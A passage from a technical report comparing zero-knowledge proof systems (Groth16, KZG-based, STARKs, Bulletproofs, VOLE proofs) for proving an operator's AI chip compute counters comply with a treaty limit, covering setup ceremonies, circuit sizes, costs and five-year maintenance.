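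The rules should also specify when to repeat the ceremony. They should cover changed circuits, insecure curves, new treaty members and suspected leaks, though the last two may require only another contribution. For each case, the rules should set a deadline and specify which old reports the operator must prove again. Otherwise an operator could keep using the old parameters while disputing the need for a new ceremony.

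### Proofs for a single verifier

A regulator that needs to convince only itself can avoid a ceremony by keeping a secret key and using designated-verifier proofs, which only the key's holder can rely on. Campanelli and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays a company to store files and wants regular proof that they are intact. In the private version, the customer uses a secret key to check authentication codes attached to the files. The customer and the company run a joint computation that reveals neither the customer's key nor the company's answer.

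One efficient family of these proofs uses vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), a protocol that gives each side half of a set of matching numbers. The regulator holds one secret number Δ for the whole session and a separate key k for each private value. For a private value x, the operator holds a tag m, where

m = k + Δx

The protocol gives the operator its tags without revealing Δ or the keys, and the regulator doesn't learn x.

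Suppose Δ = 10. A counter of 3 with a key of 25 has the tag 25 + 10 × 3 = 55. To claim later that the counter was 2, the operator would need the tag 45, which it can't compute without knowing Δ. Tags and keys can also be added across counters. If a second counter is 5 and has a key of 40, its tag is 90. The counters then add up to 8, the keys to 65, and the tags to 145, which equals 65 + 10 × 8. The two sides can therefore add up all 10,000 counters without exchanging any more data.

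Checking that a digit b is 0 or 1 takes slightly more work. The regulator computes k² + Δk, which always equals

m² + Δ(1 − 2b)m + Δ²(b² − b)

If the digit is 0 or 1, the last term is zero, so the operator can send m² and (1 − 2b)m and let the regulator combine them using Δ. If b = 1 and k = 25, the tag is 35. The regulator's value is 625 + 250 = 875, and the operator's numbers give 1,225 − 350 = 875. If the operator used 2 as a digit, the tag would be 45 and its numbers would give 2,025 − 1,350 = 675. The operator would need to know Δ to make up the missing 200. Real systems work modulo a large prime, merge all the checks using random weights, and add a random mask so that the two numbers don't reveal the digits.

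This requires the operator to do only a few multiplications per digit and no curve arithmetic. However, the regulator must do a similar amount of work, and the operator must send data for every digit. With 16-byte numbers, the 730,000 digits in the running example would take about 12 megabytes, not counting the data that links the counters to the chips.

Only the regulator can rely on the result, because it knows Δ and the keys. With those it can compute a valid tag for any counter, so it could have written the whole record. The operator could sign its messages, but a court still wouldn't know whether the regulator had given the operator Δ beforehand.

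For the regulator, the advantage of a VOLE key over a ceremony is that it can draw a new Δ for every report and has to keep it secret only until it has finished checking. A later leak can't change its conclusion, whereas the trapdoor from a ceremony has to stay unknown for as long as anyone uses the parameters. In a small treaty, the operator could hold a separate session with each state about the same signed commitments, but courts and the public still couldn't check the proof. A variant called VOLE-in-the-head derives Δ from a hash after the operator has committed to its values, so anyone can check the proof, but the proof still grows with the size of the circuit.

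### The case against ceremonies

Some people who know ceremonies well would rather avoid them. Wang and colleagues call transparent setups "obviously superior" in security, and say projects accept the risks of a ceremony to get smaller and faster proofs. PSE, an Ethereum team that built tools for ceremonies, describes in its *Retrospective* the burden that ceremonies placed on projects. *On the death of the trusted setup* is by a developer who still uses Groth16 but probably wouldn't choose it again. The developer considers a 23-person ceremony adequate for protecting consumers' privacy, but explicitly not for protecting against states.

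In compute compliance, the adversary may well be a state, and small proofs have little benefit when there are only four reports a year. CoinDesk reported in 2016 that Greg Slepak objected to Zcash because everyone outside the ceremony had to trust the six people in it. The same objection applies to a treaty, because most people who rely on its proofs will not have taken part in the ceremony and probably won't find out if their trust is misplaced.

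Kohlweiss and colleagues argue that it is better to simplify the ceremony and prove it secure than to avoid ceremonies "at all costs", as some people would after the Zcash flaw. They note that projects still choose Groth16, partly because experts have audited it so thoroughly. Wang and colleagues point out that people who trust nobody else can contribute to an open ceremony themselves. They also argue that including people with unrelated interests, and even critics, guards against collusion.

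This defence is stronger for rival states than it was for Zcash, whose developers recruited the six participants. Two states that expect each other to cheat both have a selfish reason to destroy their numbers, and each knows whether it destroyed its own, so a ceremony is adequate for them. Other people have to judge whether the two states might have colluded. A state that joins the treaty later has to make the same judgment for every report made before its own contribution.

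## The three choices compared on one compliance proof

Groth16 and KZG-based systems make short proofs but need a ceremony. STARKs and Bulletproofs need no ceremony, but STARK proofs are much longer and Bulletproofs take longer to check. How much these differences matter depends on the size of the circuit.

### The size of the circuit

Suppose each chip commits to its counter with a hash, and the operator arranges the 10,000 commitments in a Merkle tree whose root is a public input. The circuit must check that every counter belongs to the tree. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one path through such a tree takes about 1,500 constraints, so 10,000 paths need 15 million. Checking the counters' binary digits adds 730,000. The total of 15.7 million fits in 2²⁴ (16.8 million), with room for about 600 more chips.

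Most systems round a circuit's size up to the next power of two, so a circuit that outgrew 2²⁴ would double to 2²⁵. *ShadowPath* (2026), which describes a system for checking whether a credential is still valid, reports that its PLONK proving key grew from 50.5 to 100.8 megabytes when the circuit crossed a power of two. An operator that expects to buy more chips should therefore start with 2²⁵.

The estimate of 1,500 constraints is for a circuit built into a zkVM that uses Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs. A Groth16 circuit using Poseidon may need more. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) puts one Poseidon hash at about 250 constraints in Groth16. A tree with 10,000 leaves has 14 levels, so a path would need about 3,500 constraints. But since the circuit opens every counter, it could instead rebuild the whole tree once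 with about 20,000 hashes, or only about 5 million constraints.

The main omission is the chips' signatures. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Prover time comparison of GKR+Groth16 vs. Groth16 for proving MiMC hashes*, gives about 4,200 constraints for hashing a message and checking its signature under a scheme chosen to suit circuits. Other schemes need far more constraints. *Sisu* (2024), a design for linking blockchains, uses 19.2 million to check one signature of the kind Ethereum's validators use, which is more than the entire compliance circuit contains.

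| Design | Estimated constraints | Rounded up to |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the tree once | 5.7 million | 2²³ |
| Open 10,000 paths at 1,500 constraints each | 15.7 million | 2²⁴ |
| Open 10,000 paths at 3,500 constraints each | 35.7 million | 2²⁶ |
| Open paths at 1,500 each and check circuit-friendly signatures | 58 million | 2²⁶ |
| Rebuild the tree, but with counters that the chips hashed with SHA-256 | 253 million | 2²⁸ |

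The last design matters because existing chips are more likely to support SHA-256 than Poseidon, and SHA-256 takes about 100 times as many constraints. The choice of hash matters less for a STARK, since newer STARK software proves ordinary hashes quickly. The comparison below uses 2²⁴ constraints and assumes that the verifier spends about a second checking the signatures outside the proof.

### Measured and extrapolated costs

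Researchers who design hardware for zero-knowledge proofs have timed several proof systems at this size, though for other statements. In *Accelerating Zero-Knowledge Proofs Through Hardware-Algorithm Co-Design*, Samardzic, Langowski and colleagues ran Groth16 with 16 million constraints on a 32-core processor. They also ran Spartan+Orion, a transparent system that relies on hashes but doesn't use FRI. *zkPHIRE* (2025) gives figures for both and adds HyperPlonk, a relative of PLONK with a universal setup.

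The figures for a STARK with FRI are extrapolated. At 30 levels per path, as in the 1,500-constraint estimate, 10,000 paths contain 300,000 hashes. With one hash per row, the table has 2¹⁹ rows, 32 times as many as the simple table of counters described earlier. The proof grows only from about 400 to 680 kilobytes, because each query passes through five more folds and slightly deeper trees. At the speed Danga reported for leanVM, over 500,000 Keccak hashes per second, proving 300,000 hashes would take less than a second.

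The Bulletproofs figures are scaled up from a measurement by Bünz and colleagues for a circuit with 25,400 multiplications. The PLONK times are scaled up from those in the PLONK paper and in *ShadowPath*, where PLONK took 12 times as long as Groth16 to prove the same statement.

| System | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to verify | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 0.2 KB | 51 to 54 s | 4 to 10 ms | Measured at this size |
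| HyperPlonk (KZG-based) | 5.1 KB | 146 s | 26 ms | Measured at this size |
| PLONK (KZG-based) | About 0.65 KB | 6 to 11 min | About 10 ms | Proving time extrapolated, the rest independent of circuit size |
| Spartan+Orion (hash-based) | 8.1 MB | 94 s | 0.13 s | Measured at this size |
| STARK with FRI | About 680 KB | About 1 s | Under 0.1 s | Extrapolated |
| Bulletproofs | About 2 KB | 3.5 hours | 8 min | Extrapolated, one thread |

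Published Groth16 proof sizes vary more than the table shows. The explainer *Groth16* gives 128 to 192 bytes, while *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) reports a measured size of 384 bytes. Every proof contains three elliptic curve points, and its size depends on the curve and whether the software compresses the coordinates.

The proving times also leave out the time the operator needs to compute every private value in the circuit before making a Groth16 proof. *Sisu* reports that this step took 2.5 minutes for 25 million constraints because the software couldn't split the work among processors. At that rate, the step would take about a minute and a half for the compliance circuit, longer than the proof itself.

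Small tests are a poor guide to large circuits. In one such test, Ramanan and colleagues found that Bulletproofs took 1.2 milliseconds to verify and their KZG-based version took 9.7, but KZG is faster at 2²⁴ constraints. Extrapolating from a very small circuit can also greatly overstate verification time. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) tested several systems on a proof that a photograph came from within a certain area. Bulletproofs took 1.5 seconds to check 73 constraints. Scaling that time in proportion gives four days for 2²⁴ constraints, instead of eight minutes.

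The table is also unfair to Bulletproofs, because they don't need this circuit. If the chips sign Pedersen commitments instead of hashes, only the short range proofs described earlier remain, and the verifier can check them in about 3 milliseconds. HyperPlonk also does better with gates designed for a particular task, though not every circuit can use them. *zkPHIRE* reports that the proving time for one circuit fell from 146 seconds to 6 with such gates.

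The operator could also use its own accelerators. *ZKProphet* (Verma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that graphics processors generated Groth16 proofs up to about 200 times faster than ordinary processors. But AI chips have no special advantage, because the proofs use integer arithmetic and leave the units designed for AI idle. In the paper's tests, Nvidia's L40S did the main operation 1.5 times as fast as the more expensive H100.

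### Parameters and ceremony effort

A KZG setup for 2²⁴ gates contains about 2²⁴ points, which take up 805 megabytes at 48 bytes each on BLS12-381. Ethereum's list on the same curve has only 1/512 of the points needed, and the Ignition and Perpetual Powers of Tau lists use a weaker curve, BN254. But the data-storage network Filecoin ran a Phase 1 on BLS12-381 that supports circuits of up to 2²⁷ constraints, so the parties could shorten its list and add their own contributions. At the speed Baghery and colleagues measured for 2 million gates, each contribution would take about an hour and a half on 16 threads.

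Groth16 needs more data. *Zero-knowledge proofs for Aptos Keyless*, about a login system for a blockchain, estimates the proving key at the equivalent of five points per constraint, or about 4 gigabytes here. A Phase 2 participant has to change about two-fifths of these points, and so must download and publish at least 1.6 gigabytes each turn. Scaling up the estimates in *Groth16* gives 2.8 hours for a Phase 1 turn and just under an hour for a Phase 2 turn, on one thread. Two participants would need about seven and a half hours for both phases.

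These figures are extrapolations, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, agreeing on the participants would probably still take longer than the computation.

A STARK has no such parameters to download. Bulletproofs for the full circuit would need about 34 million generators (about a gigabyte), but the prover and verifier can each compute them from a public string.

### Why blockchains want small proofs

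On a blockchain, every computer in the network receives and checks every proof, and users pay for the space and computation. *Need for zkSpeed* (Daftardar, Bünz and colleagues, 2025) notes that an 8-megabyte Orion proof is about four times the size of Ethereum's largest block, so one private payment wouldn't fit. Groth16 became popular under these conditions. The paper describes a move away from Groth16 even on blockchains, because each new application needs its own ceremony.

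Only a few parties need to verify a compliance proof, and verification carries no fee. Samardzic and colleagues argue that large proofs are the better choice when there are few verifiers, and calculate that sending 8.1 megabytes takes 0.8 seconds at 10 megabytes per second. Slow proving is also less of a problem for compliance proofs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) examines zero-knowledge proofs for audits of AI systems and considers them workable where nobody has to wait for the result.

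Five years of quarterly STARK proofs would total about 14 megabytes, and monthly proofs about 41. A single Phase 2 turn for Groth16 involves at least 1.6 gigabytes, so choosing Groth16 to save the regulator storage would have the opposite effect. The operator must also send about a megabyte of commitments and signatures with each report, so replacing a 680-kilobyte proof with a 192-byte one would reduce the submission by less than half.

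Small proofs would still matter in a few settings. An operator that feared leaks might allow only a narrow channel out of its data centre, such as a printed page that its security staff could inspect. A Groth16 proof is 384 characters in hexadecimal, while a 680-kilobyte STARK would fill about 450 pages. But the signatures would have to be checked inside the proof, or they would fill hundreds more pages. With signatures that are efficient to check in a circuit, this would increase the circuit to about 58 million constraints.

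Designers could also make an accelerator that checks compliance proofs itself and stops working unless it receives a valid one every quarter. A short proof would be easy to deliver and store, but checking it requires pairings, which a small security processor may struggle to compute. Checking a STARK takes about 21,000 hashes, and the chip could receive the proof in pieces instead of storing all of it. With Groth16, the chip's owner would also have to install a new verification key after every Phase 2, and someone could swap in a compromised key during any of these installations.

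A short proof would also be better if the proof were published on a blockchain for anyone to see, because longer proofs cost more to publish there. A regulator could avoid this cost by publishing only a hash of the STARK on the blockchain and keeping the proof itself on an ordinary website.

### Five years of changes

Suppose that during a five-year treaty, the operator introduces two new generations of chips, and the parties change one counting rule and adjust the limit three times. The limit is a public input with enough spare digits, but the designers have made no other provision for change.

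| Event | Groth16 | KZG-based | STARK or Bulletproofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Phases 1 and 2 | One universal setup | None |
| First new chip generation | New Phase 2 | None | None |
| Second new chip generation | New Phase 2 | None | None |
| Changed counting rule | New Phase 2 | None | None |
| Three changed limits | None | None | None |
| Ceremonies in total | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A new generation of chips requires a new Phase 2 because the 73 bits per counter are only just enough for an H100 running at its peak rate for a quarter. A chip 25 percent faster could exceed them. Seven more bits per counter would leave room for chips more than 100 times as fast and add only 70,000 constraints.

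The Groth16 total therefore depends partly on how the designers write the circuit. If they add the spare digits and make the weights in the counting rule public inputs, the launch ceremony could be enough for all five years, as long as the new rule changes only the weights. If they write the limit into the circuit as a constant, each change to the limit also requires a new Phase 2, and the total rises to seven.

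KZG needs only one ceremony if the first setup has enough points. Doubling the list to 2²⁵ points would add 805 megabytes and leave room for a larger fleet. But if the parties had to abandon the curve, both KZG and Groth16 would need another ceremony.

Designers in other fields have weighed the same trade-off. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* uses PLONK because Groth16 would need a ceremony for every new kind of statement about a photograph. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* uses Groth16 for its main circuit, to save space and verification time, but prefers PLONK for circuits that change often. It uses Bulletproofs for its numerical bounds so that users can update the bounds without a ceremony.

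The delay from repeating Phase 2 could be a bigger problem than the work involved. If the parties needed three months to arrange each new Phase 2, the operator would be without an up-to-date circuit for nine months out of 60. STARKs and KZG-based systems avoid this delay, but every system needs a new expert review when the circuit changes.

The Bulletproofs column in the final table assumes that the verifier adds signed Pedersen commitments. With any of these systems, the regulator also has to check the circuit and the source of the counters.

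| | Groth16 | KZG-based | STARK | Bulletproofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | A new Phase 2 whenever the circuit changes | One ceremony and slower proving | Proofs of several hundred kilobytes | Slow checking if the statement needs a large circuit |
| Ceremonies in five years | 4, or between 1 and 7 depending on the design | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who can forge | All the participants in either phase, if they pool their secrets | All the contributors, if they pool their secrets | Nobody through a trapdoor, but a cheat with enough computing power if there are too few queries | Anyone who knows a relation between the generators |
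| What the regulator must check | Both transcripts, and that the key matches the circuit | The transcript, the SRS in use, and the key computed from it | The number of queries, the security proof and the verification software | How the generators were derived, and that the hash covers all public inputs |
| What a curve break does | Allows forged proofs for one circuit, or for all circuits that share Phase 1 | Allows forged proofs for every circuit that uses the setup | Leaves the proof sound, but the chips' signatures may fail | Allows false openings, until the parties move to a stronger curve without a ceremony |
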